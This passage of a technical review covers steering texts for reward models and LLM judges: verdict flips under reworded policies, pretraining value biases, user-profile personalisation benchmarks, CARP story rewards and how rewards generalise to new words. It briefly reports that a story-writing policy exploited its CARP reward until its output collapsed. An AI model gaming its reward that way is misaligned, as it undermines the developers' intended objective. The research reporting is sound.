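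Six low-cost judges changed their verdicts between equivalent versions of the prompt in 11–15% of cases. These figures include ordinary variation between runs, although five of the six judges were fairly consistent when the prompt stayed the same.

In one Korean example, the criterion was that "the counselor does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the counsellor had summarised, but then applied the rule backwards and returned the verdict "violated". If this judge had supplied the reward, the policy would have lost reward for doing what the criterion required.

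Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, did better. On short constructed conversations, it changed its verdict between the plain and negated versions in 3.5% of cases in Korean and in none in English. Claude had written all the criteria, which may have helped. Also, 9.5% of the model's verdicts were missing, mostly because its reasoning exceeded the output limit.

Some of this instability arises because the judge rereads the whole rubric for every response. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a method that converts the rubric into a fixed scoring specification, then adjusts the distribution of the scores. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the scores stayed relatively stable when the researchers reworded the rubric or reversed the order of its criteria.

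### Testing both kinds of change together

A judge that ignores the text passes every paraphrase test, so stability is desirable only if the judge also responds to changes of meaning. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested for both in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* Their judges read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then returned "safe" or "unsafe".

A language model paraphrased the policy, and three people checked that each paraphrase kept the same prohibitions, exceptions and thresholds. To change the meaning, the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks, for example by changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". Verdicts should then change only from "unsafe" to "safe".

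| Judge | Verdicts changed by equivalent rewrites, beyond repetition | Verdicts changed by the lenient policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy, 515 changed in the right direction. Rewrites that kept the meaning the same had much smaller effects. One of the most disruptive moved the exceptions from the middle of the policy to a section at the front, which changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond the usual variation.

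In Weng and colleagues' tests, the change of meaning altered 32–71% of judges' verdicts, while no type of equivalent rewrite altered more than about 10% beyond what repeating the same prompt did. These figures don't support their conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength. Equivalent rewrites had no measurable effect beyond repetition on GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model that the researchers describe as frontier-scale. It changed 6.3% of its verdicts when the same prompt was repeated, which is a fault in a reward but isn't caused by wording.

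Changing the policy from strict to lenient should reverse only some verdicts, because many actions are safe or unsafe under both. This is closer to how developers usually edit policies, but it means the correct flip rate is below 100%. The test doesn't specify how many verdicts should change, so it can't show whether DeepSeek-V3.2's flip rate of 71% is too high or Claude Haiku's 32% is too low.

### Too much, too little and side effects

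To measure the size of a change, the developer has to specify how much change the new text should cause. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, did this for language models that rewrite text. They measured four properties of each text, such as reading difficulty and formality, and treated the measurements as coordinates. A request such as "make this harder to read" then corresponds to a movement from the original text to a target. The distance between the target and the actual result is the steering error, which they split into two parts:

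- Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, meaning too much or too little of the intended change. They divide it by the size of the requested change.
- Side effects are the error at right angles to the requested direction. They divide this by the size of the change that actually occurred.

Side effects were large for every family of models tested. For Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, the median side effect was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is ideal. When asked to make a text harder to read, the model also tended to make it more formal.

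The same split works for a reward, with the weights of different qualities as coordinates. Suppose the reward is roughly a weighted sum of an answer's length, accuracy and formality, each measured in standard units. The developer replaces "prefer the shorter answer" with "prefer the longer answer" and wants only the weight of length to change:

| Quality | Weight under the old text | Intended new weight | Measured new weight |
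|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Formality | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The weight on length should have risen by 2.0 but rose by 1.5, so the miscalibration is 0.5 / 2.0, or 25%. The other two weights should have stayed the same but changed by −0.8 and 0.6, a side effect of √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0. The size of the whole change is √(1.5² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.8, so the side-effect measure is 1.0 / 1.8, or about 0.55.

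A reversal test can miss this completely. If two answers differ only in length, the shorter one wins under the old text and the longer one under the new text, so the flip rate is 100%. But suppose answer A is 1.5 units longer than answer B, one unit less accurate and one unit more formal. With the intended weights, the reward for A minus the reward for B is

1.5 × 1.0 − 1 × 2.0 + 1 × 0.0 = −0.5,

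so B should win. With the measured weights it is

1.5 × 0.5 − 1 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.15,

and the less accurate answer wins. To detect side effects, the developer also needs pairs whose verdict should stay the same when the text changes, such as two answers of equal length, one of which contains an error.

The developer can estimate the weights by scoring many responses with known qualities under each text and fitting a regression. The responses have to include unusual combinations of qualities, because if every long answer in the sample is also formal, the regression can't separate the reward for length from the reward for formality. Chang and colleagues included uncommon requests for the same reason. Llama 3.3's median steering error was 0.40 for requests to move reading difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.54 for requests to move them in opposite directions.

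If a new text doubles every weight, the measures above show a large change, but best-of-n selection still picks the same response. The doubling does matter in reinforcement learning, where it has the same effect as halving β, the strength of the KL penalty. A developer who only wants to know whether the priorities have changed can rescale each set of weights to the same length before comparing them.

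## Steering a model that already has preferences

A developer can also measure a scorer's starting weights by leaving the steering text out of the prompt. These weights are rarely zero, because a reward model usually begins as a language model and has preferences from pretraining. It acquires more from preference pairs, and a steering text has to outweigh both.

Suppose for simplicity that the text adds a fixed amount to the reward gap between two responses:

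gap with the text = d₀ + s,

where d₀ is the gap without any text and s is the shift that the text causes. Because Bradley–Terry odds are powers of e, adding the gaps multiplies the odds. Take the two answers about vaccines again, and suppose the scorer favours the two-page answer by 4 to 1 when it has no text. "Prefer the shorter answer" multiplies the odds of the short answer by 3. The long answer still wins, by 4 to 3, or 57%. An equally strong text in the other direction, "prefer the more thorough answer", gives the long answer odds of 12 to 1, or 92%.

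This pair fails a reversal test, although both texts moved the reward in the right direction and by the same amount. A developer who tried only the second text would conclude that the scorer follows instructions very well. The developer needs the score without the text to find out how much the text contributes.

### Preferences from pretraining

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced some of these starting preferences to the language models that developers build reward models on. They took questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the reward model score every entry in its vocabulary as the answer. In earlier work, they used this method to compare two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest,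 and the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

The new study tested ten leading open reward models on 54 versions of the question, using word lists that experts had sorted into agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "love" and "friends"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When the question was about the worst thing ever, these differences reversed, as expected if they reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words. The effect was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations.

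The same difference appears in the language models before any reward training. To show this, the researchers turned the formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty around. The formula gives the policy that results from a starting model and a reward. Given two models, it also gives the reward that would turn the first into the second:

r = β · log(probability under the second / probability under the first) + a constant.

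They weighted the logarithm by how likely the two models were to produce each word, so that words neither would ever use didn't dominate the result. In the shared vocabulary, "Freedom" then scored highest for turning a small Gemma into a small Llama, and "Love" scored second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

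Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models, with identical settings, on a small Llama and a small Gemma. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed only during about the first third of training. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. But reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese family of models, still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models had a large gap even after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text.

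The experiments mainly cover one-word answers and two kinds of value. They contain no steering text, so they measure how well a preference survives further training. A sentence in the prompt may shift the preference more easily. In SALMON, for example, principles against self-comment overcame a preference for self-praise without retraining. But SALMON's reward model had been trained to use principles, and most of the models Christian and colleagues studied had not.

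### Two hundred statements about one user

A steering text can describe a person instead of a standard of quality. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, tested whether scorers can use such a profile to pick the response that the person would prefer. Each profile has two parts:

- **Values.** The researchers chose 18 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, who differed in how traditional or secular they were and in whether they put security or self-expression first. They turned each person's answers into about 200 statements, such as "I have confidence in the courts".
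- **Style.** A user prefers long or short answers, difficult or easy language, a confident or tentative tone, and a warm or cold one. This gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

Together these make 288 profiles. The researchers combined them with 24 conversations, each based on a question from a real user, such as "Should I believe in God?" GPT-4o wrote two responses that leaned towards opposite values and then rewrote them in contrasting styles. With four style qualities and six kinds of pair for each conversation, the total is

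288 × 24 × 4 × 6 = 165,888 comparisons.

In four of the six types of response pair, the two responses express different values, and the correct one expresses the user's values. In the other two types, the responses express the same values and differ only in style.

Ghate and colleagues tested four prompted judges (GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and two trained reward models from the Skywork series. Accuracy was 42% without a profile and rose to about 75% for the best model with the full profile. With only the profile lines relevant to the question, accuracy was above 99%.

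Without a profile, the model scored 42%, the lowest of these figures. The researchers had expected about 50%, because they had balanced the pairs. The lower score suggests that the model's built-in preferences clashed with the profiles more often than they matched them.

The highest figure is partly a result of selection, because the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose correctly every time when it had just the relevant lines. This excluded conversations that were ambiguous even with those lines. GPT-4.1 is also a larger model than GPT-4.1-Mini, which they tested with full profiles. Some of the 25-point gap may therefore come from the selection and the difference between models rather than the length of the profile. The pairs do seem sound, since three annotators found nearly all of a sample of 200 responses acceptable.

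### Finding the line that matters

One reason for the gap is that the model has to find the relevant statement. In a published example, the question is whether to believe in God, and the profile's line "God is not important in my life" comes after dozens of statements about neighbours, immigration, crime and economic growth. Other lines are about religion but don't answer the question, such as one on whether religion is mainly about following norms or doing good to other people.

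Step-by-step reasoning sometimes helps with this. For one such user, GPT-4.1-Mini chose the response that favoured faith when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it picked out the line about God and chose the response that gave more room to secular alternatives. In the conditions that involved values, reasoning raised GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy by 5–6 points and Qwen's by 2–4. It did not help Llama or Gemini, but the researchers had switched off Gemini's own thinking and limited the length of its output. The gains were smaller when the profile contained only style preferences, probably because there are only four of those to read.

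### Style over values

The other reason is that the models gave more weight to the user's style than to the user's values. Suppose a user likes warm, long responses. One response fits the user's views on religion but is cold and short, and the other is warm and long but fits those views less well. When the prompt didn't specify which mattered more, the models chose the response with the preferred style about two times in three, an average gap of 33 percentage points. The largest gap was 47 points, for the Skywork model built on Qwen.

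Profile length doesn't explain the models' preference for style. They still favoured it when the researchers repeated the test with only four value statements, at least one of them relevant, and four style statements. Shortening the profile may therefore solve the search problem without removing the preference for style.

It is less clear whether this counts as an error. The profile doesn't rank values above style, so it leaves the conflict open, as does a rubric that doesn't specify trade-offs, but the benchmark counts the response with matching values as correct. In some conversations, for example on abortion, the other response is merely more neutral, and a user might reasonably prefer it for its tone. But for a question such as whether to believe in God, most people would probably care more about content than reading level.

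The results for the Skywork model built on Qwen are better evidence of a fault, because they include prompts that state a priority:

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No profile | about 45% |
| Values only | 52–53% |
| Style only | about 60% |
| Both, with values first | 62–63% |
| Both, with style first | about 62% |
| Both, with no priority | about 63% |

The four style statements improved accuracy about twice as much as the roughly 200 value statements, and stating a priority hardly mattered. The prompted judges, however, gained more from the value statements than from the style statements, so how developers train reward models may be part of the problem. Preference pairs often differ in length and tone, and a model can learn much from these differences without learning to identify the values a response expresses.

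### The leanings without a profile

Ghate and colleagues also tested the six models without a profile. All of them leaned towards secular responses, favouring answers in which God is unimportant, national pride is low and authority deserves less respect. They leaned more moderately towards self-expression over security, and their preferences differed on abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted. In style, most preferred long, cold and difficult text, though Gemini clearly preferred short answers.

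These leanings had only a small measurable effect on steering towards values. Accuracy was 1–2 points higher for users with secular profiles than for those with traditional ones. This comparison is imprecise, because the label "traditional" summarises several survey answers, and a traditional user may hold the secular view on a given question. *VALUEFLOW*, which studied how ten language models generate text rather than score it, also reports that some values are easier to steer towards than others.

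### Naming a group instead of describing a person

A much shorter text names a group the user belongs to. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tests whether such a label brings a reward model's opinions closer to the group's. The reward model scores each possible answer to multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. The paper converts these scores into probabilities, using the same formula that turns Bradley–Terry rewards into chances of winning, and compares them with how the group actually answered.

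For example, suppose "yes" scores 2.0 and "no" scores 0.9. The reward model's distribution is 75% "yes" and 25% "no". If 60% of the group said "yes", the distributions differ by 0.15, and the alignment for this question is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. Elle averaged this over all the questions, and tried three ways of adding the label:

| Form of the steering text | Example | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| A short biography | "I was born as a female" | 0.086 |
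| An instruction to answer as a group member | Answer as if your sex at birth were female | 0.148 |
| A survey question with its answer | "What sex were you assigned at birth? Female." | 0.064 |

All three effects were statistically significant but small, and most models matched a group better without the label. In a separate test, the labels made two of five reward models more likely to reward a stereotyped sentence over one that contradicted the stereotype, and made one less likely to.

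A small effect is not always a failure, because women and men give similar answers to many survey questions and the correct shift may be small too. But the shift often went the wrong way, which does count against the method. The reward model may have ignored the label, or it may have used the label and been wrong about the group's opinions, and the results are consistent with either explanation. The seven models were also open reward models from 2024 or earlier, trained to score ordinary conversations. Little in that training would have taught them to treat a sentence about the user as a standard for scoring.

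### Values stated and values shown

If a label is too vague and a full profile too long, a developer might use examples of the user's past choices. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested what general language models learn from these. They gave each value a companion style, so that either could explain every choice:

1. In the examples, the user always chooses an AI agent that avoids harm and speaks formally over one that promotes justice and speaks informally.
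2. The test question swaps the styles. One agent now avoids harm but speaks informally, and the other promotes justice but speaks formally.
3. The model predicts which one the user would choose. Choosing the first means that it followed the value, and choosing the second that it followed the style.

Nine models, including GPT-4.1, followed the value in only 30% of cases overall, with figures ranging from 23% to 40%. The rate stayed at about 30% whether the prompt contained a handful of examples or 40. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

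Following the style isn't illogical, because the examples fit both explanations equally well. People might also follow it some of the time, and Ashkinaze and colleagues note that values don't always guide choices. They therefore ran a version that removed the ambiguity, with an instruction to predict from the user's underlying values and not from shallow preferences. A separate check left out the examples and stated in words which value the user preferred:

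| What the model received | Choices that matched the user's value |
|---|---|
| Examples | 30% |
| Examples, with step-by-step reasoning | 25% |
| Examples, with an instruction to follow values | 33% |
| The user's value in words, without examples | 95% |

People scored 91% on the last task, so the models could recognise which option expressed a stated value, but they had difficulty inferring the value from the choices. Reasoning made this worse, and the researchers observed that the written reasons often mentioned the style. In Ghate and colleagues' test, reasoning helped GPT-4.1-Mini, possibly because the profile there stated the relevant value in a sentence, which the model could find by reasoning, while here the model had to work it out.

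The prompt in the 95% check contained nothing about the user's taste in style, so the figure shows only that stating a value works when no style preference competes with it. In Ghate and colleagues' conflicts, where the prompt stated both, the model usually followed the style preference. Together, the results suggest stating the value explicitly instead of relying on examples, and either leaving out unneeded style preferences or scoring them separately.

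### Whether newer models do better

These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models are far more capable. The tests also left little room for reasoning. Ashkinaze and colleagues limited written reasons to about 50 words, whereas a current reasoning model can work through a profile of 200 statements line by line before answering. There is good evidence that reasoning helps with explicit text, since Pan and colleagues' judges almost never broke a stated rule when they could reason first. Newer judges would therefore probably find the relevant line more often. It is harder to predict whether they would still put style above values, because an unranked profile contains no rule to follow.

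A more recent comparison of models, in *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), provides a baseline for steering but doesn't test it, so it can't show whether the problem remains. The benchmark consists of pairs in which one response meets a particular user's requirements and the other avoids them. The researchers left the user's profile out of the prompt in this comparison because they found that raw profiles made standard reward models less accurate. The scores therefore measure how often a model guesses right without knowing the user. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 72–76% of the time, depending on the subject, compared with 67–74% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 65–71% for GPT-5.1. Models can guess right without the profile because many personal requirements are things that most people like.

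The case for training on information about users is stronger, though the gains vary. Pitis and colleagues' reward model became much better at inferring preferences from a scenario after training on reversing pairs. Ma and colleagues compared five reward models fine-tuned from one Llama model, four of them with methods designed for personal preferences. Two of the four, GPO and VPL, scored about 67% on questions about lifestyle and society, where an ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 58% and 61%. They did no better than the ordinary model on questions about art, and a third method, PAL, performed at chance on every subject. The dataset has only one question per user, which puts methods that learn from several questions per user at a disadvantage.

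In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to turn a user's history into text before scoring responses. The model reads some of the user's past choices and any preferences they have stated, writes a description of the user and a weighted rubric for the current question, and scores the responses by that rubric. During reinforcement learning, it earns part of its reward for the correct verdict and part for covering the user's stated preferences, as assessed by a judge. This addresses the weakness that Ashkinaze and colleagues found, because the model has to put the inferred preference into words.

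P-GenRM improved on the best earlier results by 2.3% on average. A further 3% came from writing several rubrics for the user and adding scores based on the preferences of similar users. The final score is

average over the user's own rubrics + average over the similar users' rubrics,

so the other users together count as much as the person whose preferences the model is meant to follow. This reduces noise when the history is short. It also weakens control for anyone with unusual tastes, since a preference that similar users don't share can affect only half of the score.

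A developer can try to weaken a built-in preference directly instead of adding text to outweigh it. *SteerRM* (2026) targets the preference for formatting with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features. It suppresses the features linked to formatting without changing the prompt. On difficult pairs, where the wrong answer is attractively formatted and the right one is plain, accuracy rose by 3.4 to 10.3 points, with little change on ordinary pairs. But in a reward model built on Gemma, accuracy on the difficult pairs rose only from 39% to 45%, so the model still scored the wrong answer higher more than half the time.

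## How control depends on the words seen in training

A steering text can fail even when no built-in preference opposes it, because the scorer may have learned little about the words in the text. CARP shows this problem. Like CLIP, it scores similarity, but it compares passages of fiction with critiques instead of pictures with captions.

In *Cut the CARP*, Matiana, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained CARP on 1,378,696 pairs of a passage and a reader's comment on it, drawn from more than 80,000 stories. CARP has one text encoder for passages and another for comments, trained together in the same way as CLIP's two encoders. The researchers removed names and masked quotations of four or more words to keep CARP from matching comments to passages by the copied words.

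Matiana and colleagues score a new passage against a phrase by averaging the passage's cosine similarity to four machine-written paraphrases of the phrase, which makes the score depend less on any one wording.

CARP may also have learned unhelpful associations from the critiques. A classifier rated only 32% of them as positive, and many are about something the passage lacks. One phrase in the researchers' tests is "Could use more visual imagery". If readers mostly mention imagery when it is missing, the word "imagery" could raise the score of passages without any. The researchers didn't test for this.

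### Uneven control over a story writer

In *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues (2022) used CARP as a reward. Their policy was GPT-2, a small language model with 750 million parameters, which they had first trained on simple five-sentence stories. Given the first few words of a story, it wrote a short continuation, and CARP scored this against a phrase naming, for example, a topic or a quality of style.

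Some criteria hardly affected the stories, while others affected them too much, and the policy sometimes exploited the reward until its writing collapsed. The researchers attribute the difference to how sensitive CARP was to each criterion. Many of its scores also fell in the middle of the range, which made good and bad continuations hard to tell apart.

Uneven sensitivity to wording is a problem in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Suppose the penalty coefficient β is 0.05, and a continuation that fits the phrase scores 0.02 higher than one that doesn't for one phrase, but 0.30 higher for another. The exact solution multiplies the odds of the fitting continuation by e^0.4, or about 1.5, for the first phrase and by e^6, or about 400, for the second. No single β suits both phrases, and the developer can't tell from the words which value to use.

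### Replacing the phrase with a learned label

To find criteria that CARP could score reliably, Castricato and colleagues looked for groups among the critiques:

1. They reduced the critique vectors to two dimensions and ran a clustering algorithm. It found 91 clusters and left about half of the critiques outside all of them.
2. They read samples from each cluster, named the feature that the critiques had in common, discarded ambiguous clusters and merged duplicates.
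3. They chose six clusters that lay far apart: family, music, accidents, religion, imagery and fighting.
4. They took 1,000 examples for each and trained a new version, CARP CoOp, to predict which of the six labels fits a passage.

CARP CoOp replaces the written phrase for each label with a sequence of learned vectors, which it feeds into the critique encoder. One vector is specific to the label, and the six labels share the others. The vectors don't have to correspond to English words, so training can adjust them to separate the six labels as well as possible.

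The reward depends on the logarithm of the probability of the wanted label, which strengthens the signal. Suppose two passages have cosines of 0.30 and 0.26 with the phrase "music", and CARP CoOp gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 for the music label. The gap in reward then grows from 0.04 to log(0.9) − log(0.3), or 1.1.

The researchers then asked 25 people to read story segments and pick the intended topic from a list. The comparison included GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter language model given the criterion in its prompt, and GeDi, a method that adjusts the probability of each word as a model generates text.

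| How the stories were steered | Topic recognised | Moral character recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 37.1% | 56.1% |
| GPT-NeoX with a prompt | 48.9% | 46.0% |
| GPT-2 trained with plain CARP | 53.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-2 trained with CARP CoOp | 61.5% | 67.5% |

Guessing would give about 17% for the six topics and 33% for moral character, which had three labels (good, neutral and evil). The comparison is rather imprecise. Each person read 44 segments, for 1,100 readings in total, from 36 combinations of method and label. If the readings were evenly spread, each topic figure rests on about 183 of them, and the 8.2-point advantage over plain CARP has a margin of error of about 10 points. GPT-NeoX is also a weak baseline by current standards.

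Moral character is the more interesting test, because the critiques didn't discuss it. Plain CARP did only a little better than the prompted model there. A language model wrote and classified stories to train the new labels, and about 1,000 examples per label were again enough. The gain over plain CARP was 16.9 points, twice the gain for the topics. A modest amount of labelled data can therefore add a missing criterion, but only if someone knows in advance that it is missing.

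Castricato and colleagues call their results an "upper-bound" of sorts, since they had picked six of the best-separated clusters. They expect that training on more labels would rarely do harm. But the method doesn't accept free text, so a developer must choose one of six labels and can't ask for "music, but nothing sentimental". The reward model in *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) has a similar limit. Its training scores come from 25 written criteria, but the finished model takes only the prompt and the response as input, as in Constitutional AI.

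### What counts as unseen

Leike and colleagues hoped that training data could cover ordinary language so densely that unfamiliar inputs would be rare. Whether it does depends on what counts as unfamiliar. Suppose a scorer has trained on comparisons under two texts, "prefer the shorter answer" and "prefer the more formal answer". A new text can differ from these in several ways:

| What is new | Example | What the scorer has to do |
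|---|---|---|
| The wording | "The shorter answer is the one to prefer" | Give the same scores as before |
| The combination | "Prefer the shorter and more formal answer" | Combine two standards it has learned |
| A word | "Prefer the terser answer" | Connect the word with a standard it has learned |
| The idea | "Prefer the answer that admits doubt" | Score by a quality that never decided a comparison |

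The cases generally get harder from top to bottom, though a familiar idea can be harder than a new one if its wording is strange. It also matters whether the text was absent from the scorer's pretraining data or only from its reward data.

Reward models don't automatically handle even rewordings, the case in the first row. ReWiND, which scores robot videos, handled them much better when its training included several instructions for each task.

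### New combinations of known words

In the grid world, Bahdanau and colleagues also withheld 10% of the 990 instructions from training, and the agent did as well on those as on the others. But the withheld instructions contained no new words, and all the instructions came from a formal grammar with five spatial relations and a few colours and shapes. The default network also had a separate module for each word, which the software connected according to the grammar, so much of the ability to combine words was built in by hand. In "a red circle above a blue square", for example, the output of the "circle" module went into the "red" module.

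In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) ran a harder test in simulated houses, with commands of the form "go to X" or "move X to Y". Their reward model learned from ten demonstrations per task by searching for a reward that would make the demonstrated behaviour the best choice. They also trained a version directly on the true rewards, which a developer wouldn't normally have.

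| Reward model | Training tasks | New combinations, same houses | New tasks in new houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on demonstrations | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Trained on true rewards | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

These success rates come from an exact planner that maximises the learned reward, so they reflect errors in the reward, not a policy's difficulty learning from it. Success fell 15 points on new combinations of objects and places, and another 15.5 in new houses. The commands in the new houses used familiar words, so the look of the scenes probably caused much of the second drop. Even the version with true rewards fell 12 points on new combinations, so better feedback alone didn't close the gap.

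Zhou and Small (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, say that poor generalisation to new goals is a common problem in this line of work. To address it, they use a model that generates additional goals during training, so that the reward model is trained on a wider range of text.

A different remedy targets side effects. Suppose that in every demonstration of "stay away from the laptop", the robot also happens to keep close to the table. The reward model may then learn to reward closeness to the table, and will keep doing so when the laptop moves. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, had GPT-4o read each instruction and mark which of the 19 numbers describing the scene were relevant to it. During training, they changed the irrelevant numbers at random and penalised any change in the reward:

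penalty = Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s with number j changed, c) − r(s, c)|,

where s is the state, c is the instruction, and mⱼ is 1 if number j is relevant and 0 if it isn't. The penalty affects only the numbers marked irrelevant. The researchers also tried deleting those numbers from the input, which worked poorly with GPT-4o's marks, because a wrongly deleted number was lost for good.

The task was to hand over a mug of coffee. Each preference specified whether to stay close to, avoid or ignore each of four things (the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face), and included a similar three-way choice for the angle of the mug. Excluding the preference that ignores everything, this gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences. A reward model with the penalty ranked pairs of movements up to 15% more accurately than one without it, and needed up to 4.7 times less data.

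In simulation, however, the researchers briefly trained each model on the 30 test preferences before measuring it, so those preferences weren't really unseen. The test on a real robot is better evidence because it involved no further training on the new preferences. When the robot picked the movement with the highest learned reward, it lost 44.8% less true reward with the penalty than without it. But all the preferences still combined the same five features, so the test didn't include new ideas, such as a request to carry the mug slowly.

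Hwang and colleagues also tested incomplete instructions, such as "Stay away". GPT-5 compared the demonstration with the shortest path to the goal to infer what the person had meant, and was right in 76.4% of cases. This helps during training, when a demonstration is available, but a developer who later writes only "Stay away" hasn't given the scorer enough information.

### New words for known tasks

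Fu and colleagues encoded each word in their commands as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position for that word and 0 everywhere else. These vectors are all equally far apart, so "sofa" is no closer to "couch" than to "fridge". A word absent from training therefore has no usable meaning to the network.

Pretrained word vectors avoid this by placing words with similar uses close together. Waytowich, Barton and colleagues (2019), in *Grounding Natural Language Commands to StarCraft II Game States*, used them in a similarity scorer for a strategy game. They trained it on five commands, such as "Build a supply depot", and expected "construct" to work like "build". This is reasonable, but they tested the scorer only on new game states paired with the five original commands, where it was right 80% of the time.

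Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, tested words not seen in training. Their system, LOReL, has a classifier that estimates whether the change between a picture from the start of an episode and a later one fulfils an instruction. A frozen language model, DistilBERT, turns the instruction into a vector. The robot predicts the results of many possible action sequences and carries out the one that the classifier scores highest.

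The researchers trained the classifier on 50,000 simulated episodes with 2,311 different instructions, all generated by software. They then reworded the instructions for six tasks, and compared LOReL with the same network without the pretrained language model:

| Instruction | With pretrained language model | Without |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 56% | 40% |
| New verb ("rotate faucet left") | 51% | 33% |
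| New noun ("move dark cup right") | 51% | 39% |
| New verb and noun ("shut cabinet") | 47% | 17% |
| Free rewording by volunteers | 46% | 21% |

Pretraining clearly helped with new words. When the instructions were freely reworded, LOReL's success rate fell by 10 points, or about a fifth, while that of the network without pretraining fell by 19 points, or nearly half. Pretraining also raised success by 16 points on the original instructions, so the difference in the lower rows isn't all due to vocabulary.

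The 39% success rate for new nouns seems surprisingly high, probably because the rest of the sentence often identifies the task. The scene had only a drawer, a faucet and two mugs, so "turn" and "left" identify the faucet whatever the noun is. When the verb was also new, this clue disappeared and success fell to 17%. A test of new words needs at least two possible tasks whose descriptions differ only in the new word, or the scorer can succeed without using that word.

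All the rewordings also described tasks from training. LOReL had learned to recognise a closed drawer and only had to connect "shut cabinet" with it. The results don't show how it would score an instruction for a new task, such as stacking the mugs.

### How often CLIP has met a word

Pretraining helps less with rare words. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured this for CLIP and image generators. They collected 4,029 concepts, mostly objects with some scenes and activities, from 27 tests. For each concept, they counted the training examples that had it in both the caption and the picture, and compared that count with the models' performance.

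Performance followed the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of examples).

If b were 10 points, raising the number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 would add 20 points, and raising it to 10 million would add another 20. The trend was similar across models of different sizes and training sets. It also persisted after the researchers removed 50 million training images that closely resembled the test images, so near-copies alone don't explain it.

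Most concepts are rare, and the same ones tend to be rare in every dataset collected from the web. A developer therefore can't count on a second CLIP model to do well on words the first handles poorly. The tests included finding the right picture for a given caption, which is close to using a reward to rank different states under one phrase. But the study is about recognising things in pictures and doesn't measure rewards or trained policies.

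*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that CLIP does not need many examples of every combination of concepts. In the test pictures, each object had occurred in a model's training data, but the particular combination of objects had not. Given a caption, CLIP found the matching picture about as well for these new combinations as for familiar ones. Its success depended on how common the individual objects were in the training data, and a single rare object was enough to lower it.

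Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, reached a less favourable result. They measured how unusual a pair of words is by pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log( how often the pair occurs / how often it would occur by chance ).

If two words each appear in 1% of captions, we would expect them to appear together by chance in 0.01%. If they appear together in only 0.001%, the ratio of actual to expected frequency is 0.1, and the PMI, the natural log of that ratio, is −2.3. PMI therefore shows whether a pairing is unusual given how common each word is.

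The researchers generated 200,000 pictures, each showing a known object with a second object, and tested whether CLIP could name the first. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pictures with the most unusual pairs than for the 5% with the most typical ones. The gap was 14.8 points for the smallest model and still 13.4 for the largest. Training on photographs with pasted-in objects nearly closed the gap for similar photographs but barely changed it for the generated pictures.

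Both results can be right. Wiedemer and colleagues used real photographs, in which even a combination new to CLIP is usually plausible, and captions that could mention all the objects. Qu and Xie deliberately included very odd pairs and asked about one object while the other was a distraction. CLIP seems to handle new but natural combinations, and to do worse with two things that rarely belong together. Neither study covers relations such as which object is on top, where CLIP struggles even with common words.

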